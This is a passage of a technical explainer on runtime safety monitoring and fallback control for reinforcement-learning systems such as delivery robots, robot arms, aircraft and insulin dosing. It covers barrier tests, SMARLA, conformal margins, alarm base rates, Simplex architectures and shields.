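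The drop to 10.56% also depended on giving up the 10% limit on false alarms. Cao and colleagues used an impatient threshold with $\alpha=0.1$, for which their own theorem allows a false-alarm rate of up to 27%. Their appendix gives the results for the other thresholds:

| Threshold | Evidence needed, start to end of run | Limit on false alarms | Unsafe with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 3.7 rising to 10 | 27% | 10.56% |
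| Constant | 10 | 10% | 22.22% |
| Patient | 546 falling to 10 | 10% | 36.11% |

A team that insists on the 10% limit can therefore expect about twice as many unsafe runs as the headline figure. The impatient threshold may cause fewer false alarms than the theorem's upper bound. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised a false alarm, which supports a rate under 9.5% if the runs were independent.

Stopping the arm doesn't help it complete its task. Only 12 of the faulty runs completed their task without the stop, and 10 with it. The two lost completions occurred under the weak push, where the arm would not have left the workspace. The team then collected three more runs per task and fault to estimate and correct how each fault distorted the commands. With the correction, 101 of the 180 runs succeeded and one was unsafe. These faults were simple enough for a linear correction, but a fault that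 depends on the arm's position would probably be harder to correct.

### Using the test on a constrained policy

Cao and colleagues leave extending their method to safe reinforcement learning for future work. The method needs a fixed policy during each episode, so it could monitor a policy that has finished training. But each training update alters the policy and therefore the expected change in $B$, so evidence from before an update doesn't apply to the new policy.

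A barrier certificate limits the probability of leaving a safe set, whereas the usual constraint limits the average cost. If the limit applies to each episode's total cost, engineers could add the remaining budget to the state and treat a negative budget as unsafe. A limit on average cost would need a different certificate.

The monitor also needs state information accurate enough to compute $B$. In the robot-arm experiment, the barrier used 134 exact quantities from the simulator, including the position of every object. A real robot would have to estimate these from its sensors. A drifting sensor could make the computed $B$ rise when the true value has not, or hide a real rise. Cao and colleagues list systems with incomplete observations as future work.

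The false-alarm limit applies to one episode at a time. At $\alpha=5\%$ and 50 deliveries a day, a valid certificate could produce up to 2.5 false alarms a day on average. To limit the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 deliveries to 5%, the team would have to set $\alpha$ to 0.00005 for each delivery, which raises the evidence threshold from 20 to 20,000. With direct bets, $B$ would have to rise 20,000-fold within one delivery.

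A run without an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate is valid, because the monitor tests the condition only in the states the system visits. Engineers can plant faults here too, by adding a known disturbance, confirming that it breaks the third condition, and counting the runs in which the monitor raises an alarm before the robot gets too close to anyone.

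## Predicting a violation before it happens

A violation predictor estimates whether the current episode will break its constraint, whereas the barrier test in the previous section detects that an assumption behind a safety claim has failed. A violation and a failed assumption can each occur without the other. If the delivery robot's brakes wear out while the building is empty, its braking model is wrong but nobody is in danger. If the robot turns a corner at full speed and meets a school group, a violation may be seconds away even though its brakes, sensors and model all work correctly.

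Unlike a change detector, a predictor that learns what usually comes before a violation needs examples of violations.

### SMARLA

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictor that learns from the episodes a team has already run to test its policy. It suits policies that choose among a few actions by comparing Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action. The predictor uses only these Q-values, so it doesn't matter whether the policy works from images or sensor readings.

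The first step is to group similar states. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action $a$,

$$\Big\lceil \frac{Q(s_1,a)}{d}\Big\rceil=\Big\lceil \frac{Q(s_2,a)}{d}\Big\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up and $d$ sets how coarse the groups are. With $d=0.2$ and two actions, Q-values of (0.55, 0.31) and (0.45, 0.38) both give (3, 2), so the states share a group. Q-values of (0.45, 0.42) give (3, 3), which is a different group. In a simulated driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups.

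SMARLA then describes each episode as a list with one entry per group, which is 1 if the episode has visited that group so far and 0 if it hasn't. The list leaves out the order of visits. The team labels past episodes safe or unsafe and trains a random forest on them. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and it outputs the average of the trees' probabilities.

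While the policy runs, the monitor updates the list at each step and recomputes the probability of a violation. It raises an alarm when the upper end of a confidence interval reaches 50%:

$$\bar X+1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}\ge 0.5$$

Here $\bar X$ is the average over $m$ trees and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between them. With 100 trees, an average of 46% and a standard deviation of 30 points, the upper end is 51.9%, so the monitor raises an alarm.

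This interval measures how much the trees disagree, not uncertainty about the true risk. With 400 trees fitted to the same data, and the same average and spread, the upper end would be 48.9% and there would be no alarm. In practice, the rule amounts to a threshold slightly below 50%.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on three simulated tasks, with 1,000 episodes of each. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill and must not cross the left edge. In Cart-Pole, a cart balances a pole and must not roll too far from the centre. In Highway Driving, a car must not hit other vehicles.

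| Task | Unsafe episodes | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right | Average steps of warning | Shortest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 99% | 74.2 | 57 |
| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 90% | 104.5 | 67 |
| Highway Driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 47% | 3.1 | 1 |

The paper reports precision and recall of about 97% for Highway Driving, but these are averages over safe and unsafe episodes, weighted by how common each is. This is why they seem to contradict the last row. Weighted recall is the share of all episodes classified correctly, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would still score 94%.

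On Cart-Pole, basing the alarm on the lower end of the interval removed all 11 false alarms but shortened the average warning from 104.5 steps to 83.4. On Highway Driving, the same change only reduced false alarms from 46 to 38. The Q-values there probably don't contain enough information about what the other cars will do, and no alarm rule can make up for that. Counting how often the car visited each group improved the classification later in the episode but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

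SMARLA seems not to have been tested independently, so the evidence for it still comes from three small simulated tasks. It also needs examples of unsafe episodes, which are harder to collect from a well-trained policy. The Cart-Pole monitor learned from 2,200 episodes, of which 215 were unsafe. If only 1% of episodes were unsafe, collecting 215 unsafe ones would take about 21,500 episodes.

### Adding a margin to a forecast

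Conformal prediction turns any forecast into one with a known error rate. Engineers measure how wrong the forecast was in past episodes and add a margin large enough to cover most of those errors.

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least 50 centimetres from people, and at each step it forecasts its distance to the nearest person one second later. For each of 19 past episodes, engineers record the largest amount, at any step, by which the true distance fell short of the forecast. In order, the results in centimetres are

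2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 24, 41.

For an error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ episodes, the margin is the value in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With $\alpha=10\%$, that is position 18, so the margin is 24 centimetres. The robot should therefore raise an alarm whenever it forecasts a distance below 74 centimetres.

If the next episode is like the other 19, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the eighteenth value. This holds even if the forecast is poor, but a poor forecast needs a wide margin and causes more alarms.

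The margin holds over time because it is based on the largest error in each episode. A margin that covered 90% of individual steps would fail at about 20 of the 200 steps in an average episode.

The guarantee covers 90% of episodes, but the monitor may catch fewer than 90% of violations. If 1% of episodes contain a violation, all of those episodes could be among the 10% that the guarantee doesn't cover. This is quite plausible, because a person who steps out suddenly causes both a large forecast error and a violation.

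The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 episodes that the team might have collected. The margin from any one set has a 42% chance of covering less than 90% of future episodes, and an 8% chance of covering less than 80%. To be 95% confident of covering at least 90%, the team could use the largest error from 29 episodes as the margin, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. The Seldonian test gives this second kind of guarantee, which holds with high probability for the data in hand.

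### When conditions change

The ranking argument fails if new episodes differ from the old ones. Suppose worn brakes add 15 centimetres to every error. The margin of 24 then covers only episodes whose error would previously have been 9 or less, which is 10 of the 19. Coverage drops from 90% to about half, and the drop doesn't show up anywhere in the calculation.

Adaptive versions correct the margin as results come in. A simple one updates the margin $q$ after each episode:

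$$q\leftarrow q+\eta\,(e-\alpha)$$

where $e$ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't. With $\eta=10$ centimetres and $\alpha=10\%$, each failure widens the margin by 9 centimetres and each success narrows it by 1. After $T$ episodes, adding up the updates gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T e_t-\alpha=\frac{q_T-q_0}{\eta\,T}$$

If the margin stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the long-run failure rate approaches 10% no matter how conditions change.

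That restores the average over time, but not the protection for any particular episode. After the brakes wear, the robot has to exceed its margin at least twice before the margin reaches the 39 centimetres it now needs. The failures can also cluster in one busy corridor even when the overall rate looks right. The method also requires the actual outcome after each forecast, which can't be observed if an alarm stops the robot first.

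A new policy also changes the conditions, but engineers can calculate how, because they know how likely each policy is to choose each action. *Conformal Policy Control* uses these probabilities to limit a new policy before it acts. It caps the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing an action to that of a policy already known to be safe. Raising the cap from near zero to a very high value moves the resulting policy from the safe one to the new one.

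The method chooses the cap by estimating the risk at each setting, using importance sampling from the safe policy's records. It starts from the cautious end and accepts a setting only if all the more cautious ones it has evaluated also pass, with an allowance for the unseen next case. This avoids favouring settings whose risk happens to be underestimated. In an experiment on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved performance because the model spent fewer attempts on molecules that nobody could make. The guarantee assumes that the environment itself stays the same.

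### Using the cost critic as a monitor

A team that has trained a constrained policy already has a cost critic, which predicts harm. The obvious monitor adds the cost so far to the critic's estimate of the remaining cost and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the limit.

This works poorly for rare, severe events because the critic predicts an average cost. A 5% chance of 30 too-near steps gives an expected cost of 1.5, which is below the delivery robot's limit of 2. The monitor would raise no alarm even if the critic were perfect, and real critics often underestimate the cost.

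Engineers can avoid part of this problem by basing the alarm level on labelled episodes instead of the cost limit. If the critic usually reads 0.3 in safe episodes and 1.2 shortly before a violation, an alarm level of 0.8 may separate them, even though both readings are too low. The critic's estimates could also replace the reward Q-values in a predictor like SMARLA. Neither fix helps when the critic gives the same reading before safe and unsafe outcomes.

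When a good simulator is available, simulating what happens next can be more reliable than using the critic. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared the two as triggers for a safety filter on two simulated navigation tasks. The filter that used a learned critic had far fewer violations than unfiltered training, and the filter that used simulated runs had none.

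### Failure predictors for robot policies

Much recent work on prediction concerns robot arms that follow written instructions. Their policies mostly learn by imitating demonstrations, and "failure" usually means not finishing the task. The results therefore show how well learned monitors predict that kind of failure, but not how well they predict harm.

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to read a robot policy's internal features and output a failure score. Training requires only a label for each whole run, not the moment the run went wrong. They set the alarm threshold, which varies over the course of a run, by applying conformal prediction to successful runs. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures.

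In simulation, the two versions of the monitor averaged AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks used in training. On new tasks they scored 0.78 and 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The monitor added less than a millisecond to each decision.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that doesn't need data from failed runs. It raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's uncertainty is also high. An unfamiliar tablecloth doesn't trigger it if uncertainty stays low. FIPER measures uncertainty by sampling many possible movements from the policy and computing their entropy. It doesn't use variance because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has widely spread options, even though either side would work.

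Across five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. Requiring both signs before raising an alarm can only reduce false alarms, but it also means FIPER will miss a policy that is confidently wrong, for example when a delivery robot has learned to squeeze past wheelchairs.

False-alarm limits can fail on new tasks because the ranking argument no longer applies. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a monitor modelled on SAFE to raise false alarms in 5% of successful validation runs, but the rate on held-out tasks was 26.5%. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating such monitors on deliberately altered runs makes them more robust.

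High accuracy scores also need checking for an artefact of run length. Failed runs in these benchmarks last until the time limit, while successful ones end early, so any score that grows with time will separate them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that counting steps alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. A monitor that measured the time since the arm's last noticeable movement scored 0.979 on whole runs, but only 0.637 on an early part of each run.

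*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found the same artefact in its own benchmark and leaves open whether published detectors share it. To avoid the artefact, the paper compares only the runs still in progress at each step. Late in the task, the only successful runs left in the comparison are slow ones, but a working monitor has to tell those same runs apart from failures.

### How rare violations affect alarms

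Even a good monitor is usually wrong when it raises an alarm if violations are rare. Suppose 1% of episodes are unsafe, and a monitor catches 90% of them and flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 are unsafe and set off 90 alarms. The other 9,900 set off 495. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}=\frac{90}{585}\approx 15\%$$

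Catching every unsafe episode would raise this only to 17%. Reducing false alarms has much more effect:

| Safe episodes flagged | Alarms per 10,000 episodes | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% |

The table assumes that the monitor still catches 90% of unsafe episodes, but a stricter threshold would normally miss more of them. At 50 deliveries a day, the monitor in the first row would raise about three alarms a day, and roughly one every two days would be real.

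Test results can hide this problem, because test sets often contain a much higher share of violations than normal use. About 10% of the Cart-Pole test episodes were unsafe, and 90% of SMARLA's alarms were correct. If only 1% of episodes were unsafe, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, 45% of alarms would be correct. For Highway Driving, the share of correct alarms would fall from 47% to 12% under the same assumptions.

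The monitor's probabilities need the same correction. If 10% of training episodes were unsafe, the odds of an unsafe episode before any evidence were 1 to 9, so an output of 50% means the evidence multiplied those odds by 9. In normal use, where 1% of episodes are unsafe, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%.

The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. If a response does harm $c$, such as lost work, and prevents a violation of harm $h$ with probability $e$, responding is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above $c/(eh)$. Suppose the building's managers would accept 100 minutes of lost work to avoid one violation. Slowing the robot down loses 1 minute of work and prevents half of violations, so it is worthwhile above 2%. Stopping the robot and calling a technician loses 30 minutes and prevents all violations. Stopping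 is better than doing nothing above 30%, but better than slowing down only above 58%. If an alarm is right 15% of the time, the robot should therefore slow down rather than stop.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did a similar calculation for simulated robot arms, where an alarm stopped the run and restarted the task. They measured cost in resets and valued the time of a typical successful run at 0.1 of a reset. The highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor breaks even is

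$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{share of failures caught}\times\text{saving per catch}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail. In one set of tasks, 13.7% of runs failed. A simple monitor caught 87.9% of the failures and saved 87 steps each time, worth 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm cost 1.24 resets, because it also threw away a run that would have succeeded. The formula gives a limit of 1.0%, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, even though its threshold was meant to give 5%. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford a rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% on the two main sets of tasks.

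On those tasks, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms. Monitoring could reduce the cost when failures were more common. With a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, the monitor modelled on SAFE reduced the cost slightly.

All the failures in that study were runs that timed out, so catching one saved only time. If a failure could injure someone, $h$ would be far larger and many more false alarms would be acceptable. The overhead of the monitors fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when an alarm made the arm pause, back away and try again instead of restarting the task.

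## What happens after an alarm

The response to an alarm has to fit the time left and the part that has failed. From mildest to most severe, a system or its operators can:

- log the event and carry on
- restrict what the policy may do, for example by lowering a robot's top speed
- replace one unsafe action and leave the policy in charge
- switch to a fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted for safety
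- stop the system
- go back to an earlier policy, or retrain

Mild responses suit alarms that are often false, but they leave the fault in place, and retraining is far too slow to help the person whom the robot is crowding now. Many alarms therefore need both an immediate response and a lasting repair. For the delivery robot, they might look like this:

| Error | Immediate response | Lasting repair | What won't work |
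|---|---|---|---|
| The policy squeezes past people | Block that action or use the fallback | Retrain with more corridor episodes | An earlier policy with the same habit |
| The cost critic's estimates are too low | Go back to a policy that passed its tests | Repair the critic, then retrain | Retraining with the same critic |
| The cost function ignores fire exits | Ban waiting in front of exits | Add the missing cost, then retrain | Retraining on the same cost |
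| The model underestimates how often people step out | Lower the speed and widen the margins | Re-estimate the model and rebuild the shield | The shield built from the old model |
| The distance sensor reads 20 cm too far | Stop, or use a second sensor | Recalibrate the sensor | A fallback that uses the same sensor |
| The brakes are worn | Lower the top speed | Replace the brakes | A fallback that assumes full braking |

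A wrong constraint is the easiest of these errors to make worse. If waiting in front of a fire exit has a cost of zero, retraining the policy leaves the same incentive to wait there. Going back to an earlier policy doesn't help either, because the team trained it with the same cost function. A hand-written ban on waiting there works immediately because it doesn't depend on the cost function.

### The time budget

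Suppose the delivery robot is 3 metres from the top of a staircase and driving towards it at 1.5 metres per second when a fault begins. Once it starts braking, it slows at a constant rate and stops in 0.8 seconds. Its average speed over that time is 0.75 metres per second, so it needs 0.6 metres to stop. It covers the other 2.4 metres in 1.6 seconds at its original speed, so detection and switching together can take at most 1.6 seconds.

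In general, for a distance $D$, speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$, the time left is

$$t=\frac{D-v^2/(2b)}{v}=\frac{D}{v}-\frac{v}{2b}$$

Here $b$ is $1.5/0.8=1.875$ metres per second squared. The budget changes a lot with the situation:

| Situation, starting 3 m away | Distance closed while braking | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase, 1.5 m/s | 0.60 m | 1.60 s |
| Staircase, worn brakes that take 1.2 s | 0.90 m | 1.40 s |
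| Person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s | 1.40 m | 0.64 s |
| Staircase, 0.75 m/s | 0.15 m | 3.80 s |

Halving the speed more than doubles the time left to decide whether to stop. This is a good reason to slow down on a doubtful alarm, since the monitor can use the extra time to collect more evidence.

Suppose reading the sensors takes 0.1 seconds, the detector needs eight steps of 0.1 seconds, and the handover to the fallback takes 0.2 seconds. The total is 1.1 seconds, which is fast enough for the staircase but too slow for the approaching person. Engineers should calculate this total using a delay that the detector rarely exceeds, not its average delay, because a detector that averages eight steps may sometimes need twenty. Many of the remaining failures in the robot-arm tests happened too fast for the monitor.

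A response can also come too early. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. To find out when pilots would accept a takeover, researchers had them fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The resulting rule counts an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment it could still work.

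In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard design for switching to a fallback. It combines a high-performance controller whose safety is unproven (here, the learned policy), a verified fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them.

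The fallback can't rescue the system from every state. A robot that is 10 centimetres from the stairs at full speed will go over the edge whatever it does. The recoverable region $\mathcal R$ is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, the decision module switches to the fallback when

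$$f(s,a)\notin\mathcal R$$

For the delivery robot, a state is recoverable if the distance to the stairs is at least the braking distance $v^2/(2b)$, where $v$ is the robot's speed and $b$ is its braking deceleration. Suppose the robot makes ten decisions a second and is 0.70 metres from the stairs, moving at 1.5 metres per second. The policy proposes to continue at the same speed. After the next step, the robot would be 0.55 metres from the stairs but would need 0.60 metres to stop. The decision module therefore rejects the action, and the fallback brakes immediately, stopping the robot 10 centimetres from the stairs.

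This keeps the system safe however bad the policy is. If the current state is recoverable, either the policy's action leads to another recoverable state, or the fallback takes over and keeps the system in the region. Some shields use the same test to replace only the unsafe action, then return control to the policy at the next step. Unlike the risk-based shields, a recovery-based shield doesn't miss dangers beyond the lookahead, because the fallback can continue safely from every state in the region.

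The guarantee depends on $f$, the sensors and the fallback's brakes. If worn brakes need 0.90 metres, the robot in the example goes over the edge by 20 centimetres, even though the decision module worked as designed. Engineers can use a pessimistic value of $b$, but the robot will then stop farther from stairs and people than it usually needs to.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This suits faults that need repair, but it is impractical for a delivery robot, which would have to wait for a technician after every close call.

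If the fallback returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the system can switch rapidly between the fallback and the policy. Suppose the fallback brakes for one step, which makes the state recoverable again. The policy takes over and accelerates, and at the next step the fallback has to brake again. Hobbs and colleagues call such a design unlatched, and warn that rapid switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant for passengers. A latched design keeps the fallback in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

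Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, used a release condition for a simulated rover driving among obstacles. The rover had a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 1.6, so its longest braking distance was 0.20 metres. Adding a safety distance of 0.20 and a sensor allowance of 0.01, the fallback took over at full speed if the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 metres away after the next step. It returned control only when the distance was at least

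$$5\times 0.8\times 0.1+0.41=0.81\text{ metres}$$

The extra 0.40 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five 0.1-second steps, so control couldn't switch back immediately. For two other systems, the team simulated the learned controller for several steps and returned control to it only if it wouldn't trigger another switch in that time.

Both conditions can be met while the policy is still faulty, because they test only whether the situation is safe. A policy that always squeezes past people will do it again after the fallback has backed the robot away, and the two controllers could alternate indefinitely. After, say, three switches in one delivery, a sensible rule is to keep the fallback in control and call a person.

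The fallback also takes extra time. Phan and colleagues' rover used it in 456 of 10,000 runs, for an average of 156 steps in each of those runs. A complete run by the learned controller alone averaged 139 steps. The fallback kept the rover safe by stopping it, turning it in a random safe direction and driving it until it was clear of obstacles, but this didn't take it towards its target.

### Stored plans instead of a verified fallback

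A provably safe fallback is hard to build for a complicated system such as a group of aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one by checking individual plans while the system runs. At each step:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. An unverified backup controller adds a plan for what to do afterwards, such as braking to a stop.
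3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe and ends in a condition that can safely continue forever, the module stores it and carries out its first action.
4. Otherwise, the module discards the sequence and carries out the next action of the plan it stored earlier.

The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one, even if both controllers are faulty. If a check takes too long, the system continues with the stored plan.

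In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, above the allowed minimum of 1.7.

The team also tested simulated F-16s, using neural networks from a collision avoidance system as the backup controller. When three aircraft flew towards each other with the networks alone, two of them passed 175 feet apart. With stored plans and a limit of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. In a test with four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the new design interfered much less with the aircraft's routes because it let them pass at 1,600 feet, while the networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart.

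These are individual demonstrations, so they don't give a failure rate. The method also needs an accurate model of the system. For the robots, the decision module could allow for sensor noise or small disturbances by computing every position each robot might reach, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots. The aircraft tests didn't include noise or disturbances. With 15 aircraft, the closest distance was 1,500.5 feet, so a small error in the model could have let two aircraft get closer than the 1,500-foot limit, though that limit is three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

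### Shielding patients outside the training data

A shield can also help when conditions differ from those the policy was trained on. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested this on simulated diabetes patients. The policies recommended insulin doses and meals, and the main measure was the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

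The study covered eight constrained training algorithms, three diabetes types (type 1 with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. For each combination, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on one patient, then tested it on nine others. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met the targets of more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. On new patients, all seven missed both targets, and their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. Time in range fell from 85.3% to 75.2% for PPO-Lag, which adds the Lagrangian method to a widely used training algorithm, and from 87.3% to 76.7% for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). The eighth algorithm achieved less than 40% of time in range on both training and new patients.

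Training on one patient makes a gap like this likely, and the study doesn't show how much of it would remain after training on many. But the single-patient test shows that meeting a constraint in training is little evidence of whether it will be met for people whose bodies respond differently to insulin.

The shield uses a learned model that adapts to each patient's recent history and predicts glucose over the next two hours. For each likely action, it finds the lowest and highest predicted values. If the lowest is below 80 mg/dL, or the highest is above an upper threshold, the shield makes the action less likely:

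$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)}$$

Here $M$ is negative for a risky action. Suppose the policy gives a risky dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, and the penalty is $M=-5$. The risky dose's probability falls to 5.7%. If that probability had started at 99.9%, the same penalty would lower it only to 87%. A shield of this kind therefore works best when the policy already gives a safe action a reasonably high probability.

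Time in range rose for both of the algorithms below, but by very different amounts for different types of diabetes:

| Diabetes type | PPO-Lag with shield | Gain (points) | CPO with shield | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 85.59% | 8.05 | 85.50% | 4.70 |
| Type 2, pump | 92.95% | 14.15 | 95.05% | 13.54 |
| Type 2, no pump | 81.75% | 4.46 | 80.02% | 5.17 |

The middle row shows the paper's headline gain of 13 to 14%. Under PPO-Lag, the glucose of type 2 patients without a pump spent more time in range with the shield than without it, but it also swung more widely.

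### Why the shield pauses near the limit

The shield's rules depend on the glucose level. Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends fast-acting carbohydrates and blocks all insulin, without using the model. At 80 or above, it checks the model's predictions. Between 60 and 80, it does neither, and the policy's action stands.

Kwon and colleagues paused the checks in that range because small amounts of noise in the predictions caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. Suppose a patient is at 78 mg/dL and recovering. A slightly low prediction makes the shield recommend carbohydrates, and another five minutes later makes it recommend more. The patient's glucose then rises too far. The check also can't separate good actions from bad ones in this range. Its two-hour window includes the present reading, so at 78 mg/dL the lowest value is below 80 for every action.

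The pause leaves some patients without the check when their glucose is already too low (below 70 mg/dL). A patient at 65 depends entirely on a policy that may have learned from someone who responds differently to insulin. The paper proves that actions that pass the check keep glucose above 70 with high probability, provided the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL. The proof doesn't cover glucose levels where the check is off, or risky actions that can still occur, though with lower probability.

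A shield based on fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It gave large insulin doses for high glucose, which pushed glucose too low. It then recommended food, which pushed glucose up again. The exception was when the underlying policy was very poor. Overriding it could then be better than adjusting its probabilities. In other systems too, engineers can use a filter if the policy is right most of the time, but they need a fallback if it is usually wrong.

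### When the response is dangerous

Stopping is safe for a delivery robot in an empty corridor, but not in front of a fire exit or halfway through a lift door. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback may have to fly in circles. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but can't remove a dose it has already given, so the fallback has to act before the overdose. Locking the joints of a robot arm, as in the earlier experiment, could trap someone's hand.

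The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a part it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Each exception leaves the pilot temporarily unprotected, but pilots can also switch the whole system off, and one pilot thought that a single false recovery would probably make them do so.

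A team can write a similar list for its own system by asking what would happen if the response started by mistake in each place and during each task. For the delivery robot, "stop" might become "stop, unless you are in a doorway, in which case slowly clear it first". The team then has to test the response as well as the alarm, because a fallback that runs only twice a year can develop a fault that nobody notices until the fallback is needed.

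### Learning from interventions

Interventions change the data that engineers use to find and repair faults. Suppose the policy proposes squeezing past people 100 times, and the shield makes the robot wait each time. The log contains 100 waits with a cost of zero. If engineers train the cost critic on the proposed actions paired with these zero costs, the critic will learn that squeezing past people is harmless. If they train the policy only on the waits, it gets no evidence that squeezing past people is bad, and may do it once someone removes the shield.

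Phan and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated pendulum. In one version of training, when the learned controller proposed an unrecoverable action, the fallback's action replaced it and the controller learned from the replacement. Policies trained this way with two algorithms proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, on average after about 15 of 500 possible steps. The other version gave the proposed action a large penalty, used the fallback to end the run safely, and didn't learn from the fallback's actions. Its policies completed all 1,000 runs. Only the first version continued a run after an unsafe proposal, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

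The log should record the proposed action, the action the system carried out, and the reason for any difference. It should also mark episodes with interventions, because when an alarm stops a robot, the outcome doesn't show whether the alarm was right. Engineers can find out by replaying those episodes in a simulator without the intervention.

Phan and colleagues went further and retrained the learned controller while the system was running. In their design, called Neural Simplex, the learned controller keeps proposing actions while the fallback is in charge. A simulator predicts what each proposal would have done, and the training algorithm penalises any that would have been unrecoverable. For the rover, the penalty was 20,000, compared with a reward of 10,000 for reaching the target. The team then tested the controller without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting positions each time:

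| Retraining updates | Unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining during use was more efficient than ordinary training, probably because it concentrated on situations the rover encountered. Even 3 million more steps of ordinary training gave a smaller improvement. On a simulated insulin pump with a deliberately under-trained controller, retraining cut the number of runs with an unrecoverable action from all 1,000 to none.

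These results come from simulations in which the decision module could predict the next state accurately. The rover also faced the same obstacles in training and testing. Retraining of this kind repairs only faults that the switching condition detects. If the condition doesn't cover wheelchairs, the algorithm never penalises the policy for getting too close to them.

### Going back to an earlier version

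Rolling back to an earlier policy takes minutes, and that policy already has test results. It works well if the latest update introduced the fault. If the cause is a newly polished floor, the robot will slide under the earlier policy too, and that policy's test results will no longer apply. A team should store each policy with the cost function, sensor settings and shield it used, because nobody has tested an old policy with a new shield.

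A retrained policy needs the same tests as any new candidate, however small the change. If the policy keeps learning in service, as in Neural Simplex, no fixed test can cover it. The safety claim then depends only on the decision module and the fallback.

Before returning a repaired policy to service, a team should reproduce the original failure, confirm that the repair removes it, and then check that the alarm would still work if the fault came back. Returning the policy gradually, at first with a lower speed limit or only in a few quiet corridors, reduces the harm if the diagnosis was wrong.

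### The pause at OpenAI in September 2026

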